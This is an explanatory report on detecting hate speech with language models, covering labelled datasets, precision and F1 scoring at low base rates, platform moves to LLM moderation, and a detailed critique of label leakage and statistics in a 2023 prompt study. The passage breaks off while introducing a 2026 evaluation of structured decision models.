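# Hate speech detection with language models: explanations, context and the targeted community

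## What hate speech detectors do and how they are scored

Hate speech detectors automatically identify posts, comments and messages that attack people for belonging to a group. Social media companies use them to decide what to remove, hide or pass to a human moderator, and researchers use them to measure how much abuse a platform carries. For years, the standard detector was a small model trained only for this task on hand-labelled posts. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do the task from written instructions alone.

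Researchers have tried adding to the model's instructions a definition of hate, the name of the community under attack, the surrounding conversation and the author's identity. They have also asked models to give an explanation before answering. An addition that helps on average can still leave one community worse off than another, so researchers need to check whether verdicts improve for each community as well as overall.

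### Four overlapping labels

*Hate speech* is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. Protected groups are defined by traits such as race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. "I hate women" is hate speech but "I hate pizza" is not; both examples come from *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). *Offensive language* is rude or insulting but need not attack anyone for group membership. For example, "that referee is a damned idiot" is offensive but not hate speech. *Toxicity* is a broader label for rude, disrespectful or abusive text, whoever it targets. It covers both the referee insult and "I hate women", so a toxicity score is a poor measure of whether a text is hate speech.

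*Implicit hate* uses stereotypes, irony, coded language or implication instead of openly abusive words. *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2022) cites a tweet that admires a selfie for being "so white". The annotator took it to mean that minorities are worth less than white people. Another reader might take it as a remark about the lighting, and this ambiguity makes implicit hate hard to classify.

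Definitions of hate speech vary by dataset, platform and law, and the meaning of "offensive" varies too. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a widely used dataset, separates hate speech from offensive speech because many earlier datasets had merged them. Its annotators still recorded target groups for offensive posts, most often women, Africans and gay people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reserves "offensive" for abuse that targets no protected group. A detector's label for the same post could therefore be scored as correct under one scheme and incorrect under the other.

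### From a post to a verdict

A conventional classifier starts as a small language model, often one of the BERT family that Google introduced in 2018. Engineers train it on thousands of human-labeled posts, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The model then gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which a post counts as hateful. At a high threshold the model flags few posts and is usually right about them, and lowering the threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. If the policy changes, someone has to label posts again and retrain the model.

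A large language model needs no training of this kind. It generates text by predicting likely next words from the words it has received, and a zero-shot prompt uses this ability for classification by asking for a label without showing any solved examples. Tonneau and colleagues used such a prompt with GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI model when they tested it. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in hate speech detection and defines hate speech. It then lists five common forms, from threats and dehumanization to subtle animosity, and instructs the model to treat merely offensive or political posts as non-hate. It ends with the post and an instruction to answer with a single digit, 1 for hate or 0 for non-hate, which an ordinary program can read. The model itself doesn't change, so applying a new policy requires only a new paragraph in the prompt.

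When a model answers only with a digit, the operator has no threshold to adjust unless the service also reveals how probable the model found each digit. How readily the model labels a post as abusive depends on how its developer trained it. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two models tuned to follow instructions, labelled too few posts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which their developers had also tuned on human preferences, labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across datasets and prompts. All of these models are old now, so an operator has to measure whether a current model labels too few posts or too many.

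Checking every post with a large language model is often too slow and expensive for a big platform. Kath and colleagues therefore describe using smaller models to check most posts and the language model for unclear cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model further on labelled posts, and some build a moderation model, which is trained specifically to flag content that breaks a policy.

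### Platforms are changing tools

Perspective API, run by Google's Jigsaw unit, is the best-known scoring service. It takes a comment and returns scores for attributes such as toxicity or identity attack. Publishers used it to screen comments, and researchers used it to label data, filter training text and grade other models. Jigsaw is closing the service, which will stay active until December 31, 2026, and is offering no direct support for migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Its stated reason is that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

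Meta, the largest platform company, is moving to language models at the same time. It announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside moderation contractors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools Meta was testing were built on large language models. By June they had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, according to unnamed insiders interviewed by the Financial Times, as reported in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta wants to hand over more than 90% of the review workload for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

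Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works for hate speech. The test results in Meta's March announcement concern scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation. In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes the company's reply that on average the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. These averages cover all kinds of violating content, so the systems could still perform poorly on hate speech, or on one language or community.

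Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its content decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humor and coded language poorly. On October 1, 2026, the Board opened research on moderation with language models, drawing on confidential early access to Meta's system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for, among other things, ways to let models analyze context without introducing bias or invented facts.

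### The datasets

Experiments on hate speech detection need posts that annotators have already labelled. Researchers often reuse the same handful of English datasets, and for this report the most important part of them is the information annotators recorded besides the label.

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and selected the groups it targeted, and the majority label was used. Only hateful and offensive posts have a rationale, the words that annotators highlighted to justify the label. Rationales average between five and six tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), in posts that average about 23. Agreement on the labels was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 919 cases, the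 three annotators chose three different labels. Mathew and colleagues found the posts by searching for words from a list, so the collection contains many open slurs.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset, also known as Implicit Hate, that focuses on implicit hate in tweets from prominent American extremist groups. The version in *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection* has 12,143 tweets, of which 5,791 are implicit hate and only 567 explicit. Each implicit tweet is labeled with its target group and an implied statement, in which an annotator spells out what the tweet means, usually in the form "immigrants do such-and-such". Harmless tweets have no implied statement, a difference that anyone giving these statements to a model has to account for.

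Social Bias Frames, from 2020, combines several of these layers for about 45,000 posts. Annotators recorded whether a post was offensive, whether the offence seemed intended, which group it targeted, what it implied about that group, and whether the author seemed to belong to it. Civil Comments is far larger, with about 2 million comments from a defunct commenting platform, but its labels are simpler. Jigsaw used it for a public machine-learning competition. Its main label is the share of annotators who found a comment toxic, and for part of the collection annotators also noted which identities a comment mentions. These identity labels cover any mention, so a comment that praises a mosque would still carry the Muslim label. ToxicSpans takes some 10,000 comments from the same platform and marks the exact characters that make each one toxic, but does not label the target.

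*HateCheck* is a suite for testing hate speech detectors, not training them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) argued that a good score on posts held out from the training collection can hide specific weaknesses, because the training and test posts share the same gaps and biases. They drew up 29 functional tests from earlier research and interviews with civil society groups, and wrote short sentences for each. Many of the sentences are templates with a slot for the target group, which is filled with one of seven: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. If a detector's verdict changes when only the group changes, the group's name caused the change.

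The suite also includes harmless sentences that share vocabulary with the hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or closeness, because most of these languages have no direct equivalent.

### Scoring a detector

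Suppose a detector checks 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. It catches 80 of the hateful posts, misses 20, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones.

Suppose a detector checks 100 hateful posts and 900 harmless ones, and flags 80 of the hateful posts and 90 of the harmless ones. Its *recall* is the share of hateful posts it catches, which is 80%. Its *false-negative rate* is the share of hateful posts it misses, which is 20%. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags, which is 10%. Its *precision* is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 80 out of 170, or about 47%, so more than half the flags are mistakes.

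The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the hate class this gives about 0.59. For the harmless class, the detector leaves 830 posts unflagged, 810 of them correctly, which gives a precision of about 98%, a recall of 90% and an F1 of about 0.94. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.76 here, and counts each class equally however many posts it has. Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that never flags anything would get 900 of the 1,000 posts right, more than this detector's 890.

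Macro-F1 is usually the main score reported in this field. It does not show whether a detector's errors are misses or false alarms, or whose posts it misclassifies. Finding out whose posts are affected requires separate measures for each group.

### When hate is rare

One post in ten is hateful in the worked example, and nearly three in ten are in HateXplain. Tonneau and colleagues measured the share on Twitter, starting from all 375 million public tweets posted on a single day in September 2022. They sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's own policy. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, about a hundredth of the share in HateXplain.

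Here is what happens to the detector from the example at that rate, if its recall and false-positive rate stay exactly the same.

| | 1,000 posts, 10% hateful | 100,000 posts, 0.29% hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 80 of 100 | 232 of 290 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 90 | 9,971 |
| Precision | 47% | 2.3% |
| Hate F1 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

About 98 of every 100 flags are now wrong, although the detector is no worse than before. There are so many harmless posts that the tenth it wrongly flags far outnumber the hateful posts it catches. For half its flags to be right, it would need a false-positive rate of roughly 0.23%.

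Tonneau and colleagues saw this pattern in practice. No threshold gave any of the trained classifiers both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Perspective ranked tweets best among the trained models in all eight languages, but its average precision ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French. Average precision summarizes precision across thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were the largest source of false alarms and made up 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it.

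The definition of hate speech in GPT-5.1's prompt was broader than the annotators'. It included subtle negativity towards a group and support for hateful figures, while the annotators' definition referred to direct attacks and incitement to violence. Some of the model's false positives may come from this mismatch. The human labels are also uncertain, with a Fleiss' kappa (another agreement score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.50, and no detector can match labels more consistently than people apply them.

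Ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful was much easier than deciding whether each one was. About half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores, so a classifier can prioritize tweets for people to review and leave the decision to them. Twitter was making little use of this. About 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting. With other traits of the tweet and its author held constant, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to.

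In a simulation where moderators reviewed the highest-ranked tweets first, the company's reported number of moderators would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate reflects how companies allocate resources. That conclusion seems right for a pipeline with human reviewers. For a platform that wants to remove the reviewers, their detection results count against it, and any signal that lowers false positives on ordinary posts would be valuable.

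### Attacked, speaking, judging

Many of the signals that researchers add to a prompt concern the identity of the person or group under attack, the author of the post, or whoever judges the post. The judge may be a crowdworker, a moderator or a model told to answer as a particular kind of person.

The community a post mentions, the one its author belongs to and the one it attacks are easy to confuse because all three can be the same. For example, a Black user might greet a friend with a reclaimed slur. The word refers to Black people and the speaker is Black, but the greeting attacks nobody. A crowdworker who sees only the text may still label it hateful, and a model trained on that label will repeat the mistake. HateXplain records the target community but not who wrote the post, so the error couldn't be detected from the data.

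Who judges a post can affect the verdict even when the other two factors stay fixed. Kath and colleagues describe work in which annotators' psychological traits predicted how many messages they called harmful. A persona prompt changes the judge by telling a model to assess a post as, for example, a Muslim reader would. This differs from telling the model that the post targets Muslims, which supplies a fact about the post.

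## Adding explanations and the target group to the prompt

In *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment to compare definitions, explanations and target groups as additions to one prompt. The work came from the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, where some of the same researchers had helped build HateXplain. They reported that adding the target group improved performance by roughly 20 to 30% on average, and that adding explanations improved it by 10 to 20%. They suggested that new datasets should almost always record the target as well. Their models are obsolete, but later experiments add the same information in much the same ways, so any of them can repeat the problems in the 2023 design.

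### Ten prompts and three models

The three models were GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version) and the slightly older text-davinci-003 ("davinci" below), both from OpenAI, and Flan-T5-large, a much smaller open model from Google. All three received zero-shot prompts.

The test posts came from three datasets. HateXplain supplied 1,924 posts, of which 594 were hate speech, 548 offensive and 782 normal. Implicit Hate supplied 2,147, of which 710 were implicit hate, 108 explicit hate and 1,329 harmless. ToxicSpans contains only toxic comments, so the researchers took 1,000 of them and added 1,000 non-toxic ones from Civil Comments.

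The plain prompt lists the possible labels, asks for one of them and nothing else, and gives the post. The other prompts build on it.

| Prompt | Addition to the plain prompt | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | label |
| Definition | a definition of each label | label |
| Explanation supplied | the annotators' explanation | label |
| Explanation requested | an instruction to explain the label | label, then explanation |
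| Target supplied | the group the annotators recorded | label |
| Target requested | an instruction to name the targeted group | label, then group |

Each of the last four also has a version that includes the definitions, which makes ten prompts in all.

Researchers copied *supplied* signals into the prompt from the human annotations, while the model had to produce *requested* signals itself. A platform checking a new post has no annotations to supply, but it can ask the model for an explanation or a target group. The results for requested signals are therefore the better guide to what a working detector could achieve.

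For HateXplain and ToxicSpans, the explanations were rationales, and a model asked for an explanation had to extract words from the post. For Implicit Hate, they were implied statements, and the model had to write an explanation of 15 words.

In every version that requested an explanation or target, the label came first. Language models write from left to right, so the request could influence the label, but the explanation or target that the model wrote afterward could not. When a prompt asks for the reasoning before the label, the label can draw on that reasoning.

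### Results by model

These are the macro-F1 scores for each addition on its own.

| Dataset | Model | Plain | Definition | Explanation supplied | Explanation requested | Target supplied | Target requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| | davinci | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
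| Implicit Hate | GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61* | 0.35 |
| | davinci | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.68* | 0.47 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57* | 0.63 |
| ToxicSpans | GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.68 | – | 0.69 |
| | davinci | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | – | 0.64 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | – | 0.56 |

*Without the explicit hate posts, so not comparable with the plain score in the same row. ToxicSpans has no target annotations to supply.

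Adding the target group to the prompt worked best on HateXplain, where it raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.39 to 0.52 and davinci's from 0.45 to 0.57. Flan-T5, which scored highest of the three with the plain prompt, fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

The percentages look large partly because the starting scores were low. Picking among HateXplain's three labels at random would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33, so GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt was barely better than chance. The same 13-point gain would have been a 22% improvement for Flan-T5. A small BERT classifier trained on HateXplain scored about 0.70 on the same test, well above GPT-3.5 or davinci with any prompt. But it detected only 20% of the toxic comments in ToxicSpans, which it was not trained on.

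Almost any addition to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score on HateXplain. Supplying the true target raised it by 13 points, asking the model to name the target by 11, adding a definition by 10, and asking for an explanation by 9. It is therefore doubtful that the target's identity explains the gain. The plain prompt may have worked badly with this model, so that any further instruction about the task raised the score to around 0.50. With Davinci, supplying explanations and targets also raised the score on HateXplain, but adding the definition or asking for the target or an explanation lowered it.

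Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, requesting the target lowered macro-F1 by about 1 point on average, and requesting an explanation raised it by about 1 point. Individual results moved by as much as 13 points in either direction. Flan-T5 had one of the biggest gains, rising to 0.82 on ToxicSpans when asked for an explanation, but that figure may be a misprint. Its accuracy was 0.78, and when half the comments are toxic, macro-F1 can exceed accuracy only if some of the model's answers contain no valid label. Accuracy still rose from 0.70, so some of the gain is probably real.

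Combining these additions to the prompt mostly did not help. Davinci scored 0.37 on HateXplain with a definition and 0.41 when asked for an explanation, but 0.34 with both. GPT-3.5 scored 0.61 on Implicit Hate when given the target, but 0.55 when the prompt also contained definitions. Adding definitions also nearly always made the requested explanations less similar to the annotators'.

Flan-T5 was one exception. On HateXplain, it did worse with either the definition (0.47) or the target (0.55) than with the plain prompt, but with both it reached 0.62, its best result on that dataset. Roy and colleagues don't explain this. The three models respond so differently that the effect of combining additions to the prompt probably can't be predicted from the effect of each one alone.

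### The supplied target can give away the answer

The Implicit Hate annotators recorded a target only for implicit hate. Roy and colleagues therefore gave every harmless post the target "none" in the prompt and dropped the 108 explicit posts, which attacked someone but had no recorded target. The test then consisted of 710 hateful posts, each with the name of a group, and 1,329 harmless posts, each with the word "none".

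A model could get every one of these right by answering "implicit hate" whenever the prompt named a group, without using the post. This is *label leakage*, where the extra input reveals the correct answer. A good score on such a test therefore can't show that knowing the target helps a model understand a post.

Dropping the explicit posts also made the task easier. They were only 5% of the test set but counted for a third of the macro-F1 score. Without them, the plain prompt's score rises from 0.32 to 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.36 to 0.68 for davinci. Roy and colleagues used these corrected baselines for their comparison. Adding the target to the prompt then improves the score by 9 points (17%) for GPT-3.5 and not at all for davinci.

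The paper gives no corrected baseline for Flan-T5. The model's score fell from 0.63 to 0.57, or about 10%, but the first score was measured without explicit posts and the second with them. Since the correction raised the baseline of both other models, Flan-T5's true loss may well be larger.

The correction fixes the problem of the missing class but does not remove the leak. The leak made a perfect score possible, yet the models gained surprisingly little from it, and GPT-3.5 reached only 0.61. Under every version of the prompt, its most common mistake was to label harmless posts as implicit hate, even when the prompt gave the victim as "none". The model may have given little weight to that part of the prompt. The wording may also have contributed to the error, since the template asks for a classification "with respect to the victim community", which suggests that there is one.

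The targets in HateXplain reveal less about a post's label, because normal posts can have targets too. Mathew and colleagues asked annotators to select the communities a post mentions, and their bias tests rely on normal posts that mention a community. The dataset's Hugging Face page also describes the target field as a list of communities present in the post. The field exists for every annotator, whatever label they chose.

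The target field could still leak some information about the label. Elsewhere, Mathew and colleagues describe the annotators' task as deciding which groups the hateful or offensive speech targets. An annotator who understood the task that way would have left the field empty for a harmless post. If the field is empty more often for normal posts than for hateful ones, an empty field suggests that the post is normal. Roy and colleagues don't say what their prompt contained when the field was empty, or how often that happened.

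The same field can also mislead the model. If a friendly post is labeled "Islam", the prompt presents Muslims as its victims, which could lead the model to flag it. Separate scores for normal posts with and without a target would show how much each of these effects matters, but the published results give only totals.

Over the six tests with a supplied target, the average improvement is about 4 points, or 10%, using the corrected baselines where they exist. This is much smaller than the headline gain of 20 to 30%. Only the two OpenAI models on HateXplain come near that range. HateXplain is also the only dataset where the improvement could reflect a real effect, because the leak there is at most partial.

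### Supplied explanations leak too

Harmless posts have no rationale, so Roy and colleagues used the whole post as the explanation in the prompt. For a hateful HateXplain post, the explanation was only a handful of words. A program that compared the length of the explanation with the length of the post could therefore separate nearly all the normal posts from the rest, although it couldn't tell hate speech from offensive language. On ToxicSpans, which has only two labels, the same program would get almost everything right.

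In the Implicit Hate dataset, the explicit and harmless posts both repeated themselves in this way. Only the implicitly hateful posts came with an implied statement, which makes these hard posts easy to classify.

Adding explanations to the prompt had uneven results. On ToxicSpans, it raised Flan-T5's score from 0.69 to 0.83 and GPT-3.5's from 0.68 to 0.74, but lowered davinci's from 0.71 to 0.64. On Implicit Hate, Flan-T5's score fell by 9 points. On HateXplain, scores rose by 5 points for GPT-3.5, 7 for davinci and 1 for Flan-T5.

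Replacing the filler text would not make this a fair test of a detector, because the explanation is available only after someone has judged the post hateful and highlighted the words that make it so. Supplying the explanation can instead test whether a model follows a human's reasoning once it has been given that reasoning.

Researchers can easily check for this kind of leak by scoring a rule that uses only the extra information, not the post. If the rule does much better than guessing, the extra information reveals the label. *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* does not report this check for any of its results.

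### A p-value of 0.99

Roy and colleagues compared the plain prompt with the best addition for each model and dataset, and they describe the differences as significant. For davinci on HateXplain, however, they report a p-value of 0.9946. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference significant, and one this high means the test found practically no sign of a difference, although macro-F1 rose by 12 points. The p-value may be a misprint.

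The choice of test could also explain it. Roy and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which measures whether values in one sample tend to be higher than those in another. The test assumes independent samples, but the model labelled the same posts with both prompts. They don't say which values they compared. If they compared the labels as numbers, the test would detect a change in how often the model used each label, whether or not more of the labels were correct.

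A model could then become much more accurate and still get a p-value near 1 if it used each label about as often as before. It could also get a tiny p-value with no improvement, and this seems to have happened with davinci on Implicit Hate. The reported p-value there is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, yet the corrected macro-F1 is the same with and without the target. McNemar's test, which counts the posts that only one of the two prompts got right, would have been a better choice.

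### Which posts the models got wrong

The two OpenAI models mostly erred by flagging too much. On HateXplain, their most frequent mistake was labeling normal posts as offensive, and on ToxicSpans they often labeled harmless comments as toxic. Flan-T5 made the opposite mistake on HateXplain, labeling hateful and offensive posts as normal. Adding a definition could also change the direction of an error, as GPT-3.5 tended to label offensive posts as hate speech without a definition and hate speech as merely offensive with one.

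To find out what kinds of posts were difficult for the models, Roy and colleagues picked out posts that all three had misclassified and explained badly, used a topic model to group them by vocabulary, and named the groups by hand. This method shows what kinds of errors occur, but not how common they are.

Many of the false alarms contained words about race or politics. All three models labelled a post giving the unemployment rates of Black and white Americans as implicit hate. They did the same with posts that merely used the word "racist", and they flagged partisan opinions and comments disputing a news report as toxic. They missed some hateful and offensive posts that contained unfamiliar slang, words with both an ordinary and an insulting meaning, or a negation. They also missed comments whose toxicity was only implied.

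Adding the target group to the prompt probably wouldn't have prevented the false alarm about unemployment. The post already names Black people, and that mention of race may have caused the error. The missing information was that the post attacked nobody, and the name of a group doesn't provide that.

### When the model has to find the target itself

New posts on a platform have no annotated target group. The platform can still use the target as a signal if a model predicts it, and there are two ways to set this up.

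In *predict-then-classify*, one model predicts the post's target, and a classifier then receives the post and the predicted target. The two models can be different, and an operator can inspect the predicted target before the classifier labels the post. But if the prediction is wrong, the classifier still receives it as fact.

In *joint prediction*, one model produces both the target and the verdict. A single prompt can ask a language model for both, as in the 2023 experiment that requested the target. A trained classifier usually has a shared part that processes the post and a separate output layer for each task. Engineers train it to reduce a weighted sum of the errors on all the tasks, hoping that learning to recognize targets will also improve the verdicts.

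A predicted target differs from an annotated one in an important way. When a human names the target, the prompt gains a second reader's understanding of the post. When a model predicts the target from the text, the prediction depends on the text alone. If *x* is the post and *f(x)* the predicted target, then

P(hateful | *x*, *f(x)*) = P(hateful | *x*)

so a classifier that already made the best possible use of the post would gain nothing from the prediction. Real classifiers fall short of that, and they can benefit if the target model has learned something from other data or if the extra step makes them use information they would otherwise overlook. Still, there is no reason to expect gains from annotated targets to carry over to predicted ones.

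#### Targets on harmless posts

A fair test of adding the target group to the prompt needs harmless posts that also have targets. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) combined and relabelled five earlier collections, including HateXplain and ToxicSpans, to build a dataset that contains such posts. Six students labelled 11,498 texts by hand, first choosing one of 24 target categories (including "no target") and then judging toxicity.

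In this dataset, the target is a fairly weak predictor of the label. About 53% of the texts with a target are toxic, compared with 38% of those without one. The texts without a target are often insults aimed at an individual or plain profanity. Flagging every text that has a target scores well on the Implicit Hate test, but would be right for only 56% of the texts here.

Atil and colleagues then tested whether specifying the targeted group helps, either by naming it in the prompt or by telling the model to answer as a member of the group. They report no differences between the methods, but their figures for the prompts that name the target do seem to show a difference for two of the models.

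| Model | F1 without target | F1 with target | Toxic texts missed, without | Toxic texts missed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.71 | 15% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.70 | 17% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 14% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.80 | 10% | 8% |
| RoBERTa (trained) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 18% | 17% |

GPT-4o and Claude missed about twice as many toxic texts when the prompt named the target group, while their precision rose only slightly. The other models hardly changed. All of these models are a generation or more behind current ones, so the direction of the effect may be different today, but these results show no gains like those from 2023.

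The "no target" category may be part of the cause. It applies to about 29% of the toxic texts in the test set, and a model that reads "no target" may infer that the text is harmless because nobody is under attack. That inference would be reasonable for hate speech but is wrong for toxicity. Something similar could explain why Flan-T5 fell to 0.56 on ToxicSpans when it had to name a target, since it began to classify toxic comments as harmless under that prompt. Neither team broke down its results in a way that would confirm this explanation.

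Atil and colleagues don't say whether the targets in this test came from the annotators or from a model. They refer to "prior knowledge" of the target, which suggests that the targets came from the annotators, in which case even correct targets didn't help.

#### The cost of a wrong target

Targets are hard to predict. On the same dataset, the best model, a trained BERT classifier, predicted the right category for 76% of the texts, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 74% for Claude. A system that predicts the target before classifying the text would therefore use the wrong target for about one text in four. People also find it difficult to identify the target, although the students agreed more about the target (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66) than about whether a text was toxic (0.56). Adding solved examples to the prompt improved target prediction for all four language models that Atil and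 colleagues tested this way.

In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) report the newest test of the effects of such mistakes. They trained small classifiers, built on a compact version of BERT, to predict whether annotators from a given racial group would find a post toxic. Their main dataset was Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. It suits this test because its annotators recorded targets even for posts that were not hateful, including supportive ones. Only 48 posts in the collection have no target, according to *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024).

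Gupta and colleagues ran every classifier twice, once with the annotators' targets and once with targets that a separate model had predicted from the text. The second run used predicted targets in both training and testing, so the classifiers could adapt to the prediction errors. Macro-F1 still fell from 0.65 to 0.59 for the best classifier, which uses both the annotator's group and the target, and from 0.49 to 0.45 for one that uses only the target.

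They call this decrease modest and point out that the ranking of the classifiers stayed the same. But a loss of 4 to 6 points is about as large as the average gain from supplied targets in the 2023 experiment, so it could cancel a benefit of that size. Because every classifier in their experiment received either an annotated or a predicted target, the results show how much worse predicted targets are than annotated ones, but not whether they are better than no target.

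#### Asking for both answers at once

The 2023 experiment remains a direct test of joint prediction with a prompt, and asking for the target slightly lowered macro-F1 on average. However, the label came before the target, so the model could not use the target to decide the label. Some newer prompts reverse the order. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), the model first identifies which groups a comment is "directed at or about", then answers ten survey questions about the comment, the last of which is whether it is hate speech. The wording covers groups that a comment merely discusses, and "none" is an option, so naming a group doesn't commit the model to calling the comment hateful.

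*Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Saha, Asib and Hoque, 2025) compared trained classifiers on Bangla posts. A joint system predicted the type of hate, its severity and its target (an individual, an organization, a community or society at large), while separate systems each predicted one of these. The joint system correctly identified the target of a post mocking voters of the Awami League, a Bangladeshi political party, where the separate system had failed. But it misclassified a crude insult against a named man as abusive, though the separate system had correctly classified it as profane. The overall scores, all close to 73%, don't show which approach is better, because the joint score averages three questions and each separate score covers only one.

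Many published results on target prediction aren't relevant to detection. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, tests target prediction only on tweets already known to be hateful, but a detector that needs the target to decide whether a tweet is hateful has to predict the target before knowing that. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) is more relevant because its task is to identify the group a text targets or merely refers to, without information about whether the text is hateful.

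Errors in predicted targets are also more common for some communities than others. In ParsHate, 76% of the hateful tweets attack political targets, which leaves a model few examples of the other categories to learn from. In experiments by Atil and colleagues, the smallest Llama model's accuracy at recognizing the target differed by 42 percentage points between texts about Black people and texts about white people. A classifier given such predictions would receive less reliable information about some communities than others.

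## Adding a written definition or policy

A moderation prompt can include the rule that the model should apply. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) represents such a prompt as an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C, and the model estimates the probability that C violates P. An operator can change P without retraining the model, so the same model could serve a platform that bans all group insults, a platform that bans only threats, and a country whose law protects a different list of groups.

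Most experiments on hate speech use a single paragraph of policy, but real policies are much longer. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and about 26,000 in Meta's. In the 2023 experiment, a short definition raised some scores and lowered others, and newer tests have had similarly mixed results.

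### The same post under two definitions

Dynamic is a dataset of texts that annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. It defines hate as abuse of groups that are vulnerable, marginalized or discriminated against, and explicitly excludes attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals. HateCheck's definition instead covers abuse based on protected characteristics such as sex, race and sexual orientation, whichever group is targeted.

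The invented post "Men are pigs and shouldn't be allowed to vote" is hate speech under HateCheck's definition, because it abuses people for their sex, but not under Dynamic's. A model with one fixed idea of hate speech will misclassify it under one of the two definitions. However, HateCheck has no hateful sentences about men, so a model could ignore this part of HateCheck's definition without losing points.

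### Four datasets, with and without their definitions

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos tested whether giving a model a dataset's own definition of hate speech brings its answers closer to that dataset's labels. Their October 2026 evaluation, HateDecide, used 4,120 texts from Dynamic, 3,203 from Measuring Hate Speech, 1,924 from HateXplain and 3,728 from HateCheck.

The study focused on *structured decision models*, which take a question and a list of allowed answers and return one answer with a score for each option. It tested six configurations. Jev is a commercial service, and the other five run locally: Laya, Decider, Bespoke-Nimble, and SemIf with a smaller and a larger Qwen model. The baselines were two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol), an older zero-shot classifier, two small classifiers trained on the datasets, and CoPE. CoPE is a moderation model that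 Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues introduced in *CoPE* (2025) and trained to apply whatever policy its prompt contains.

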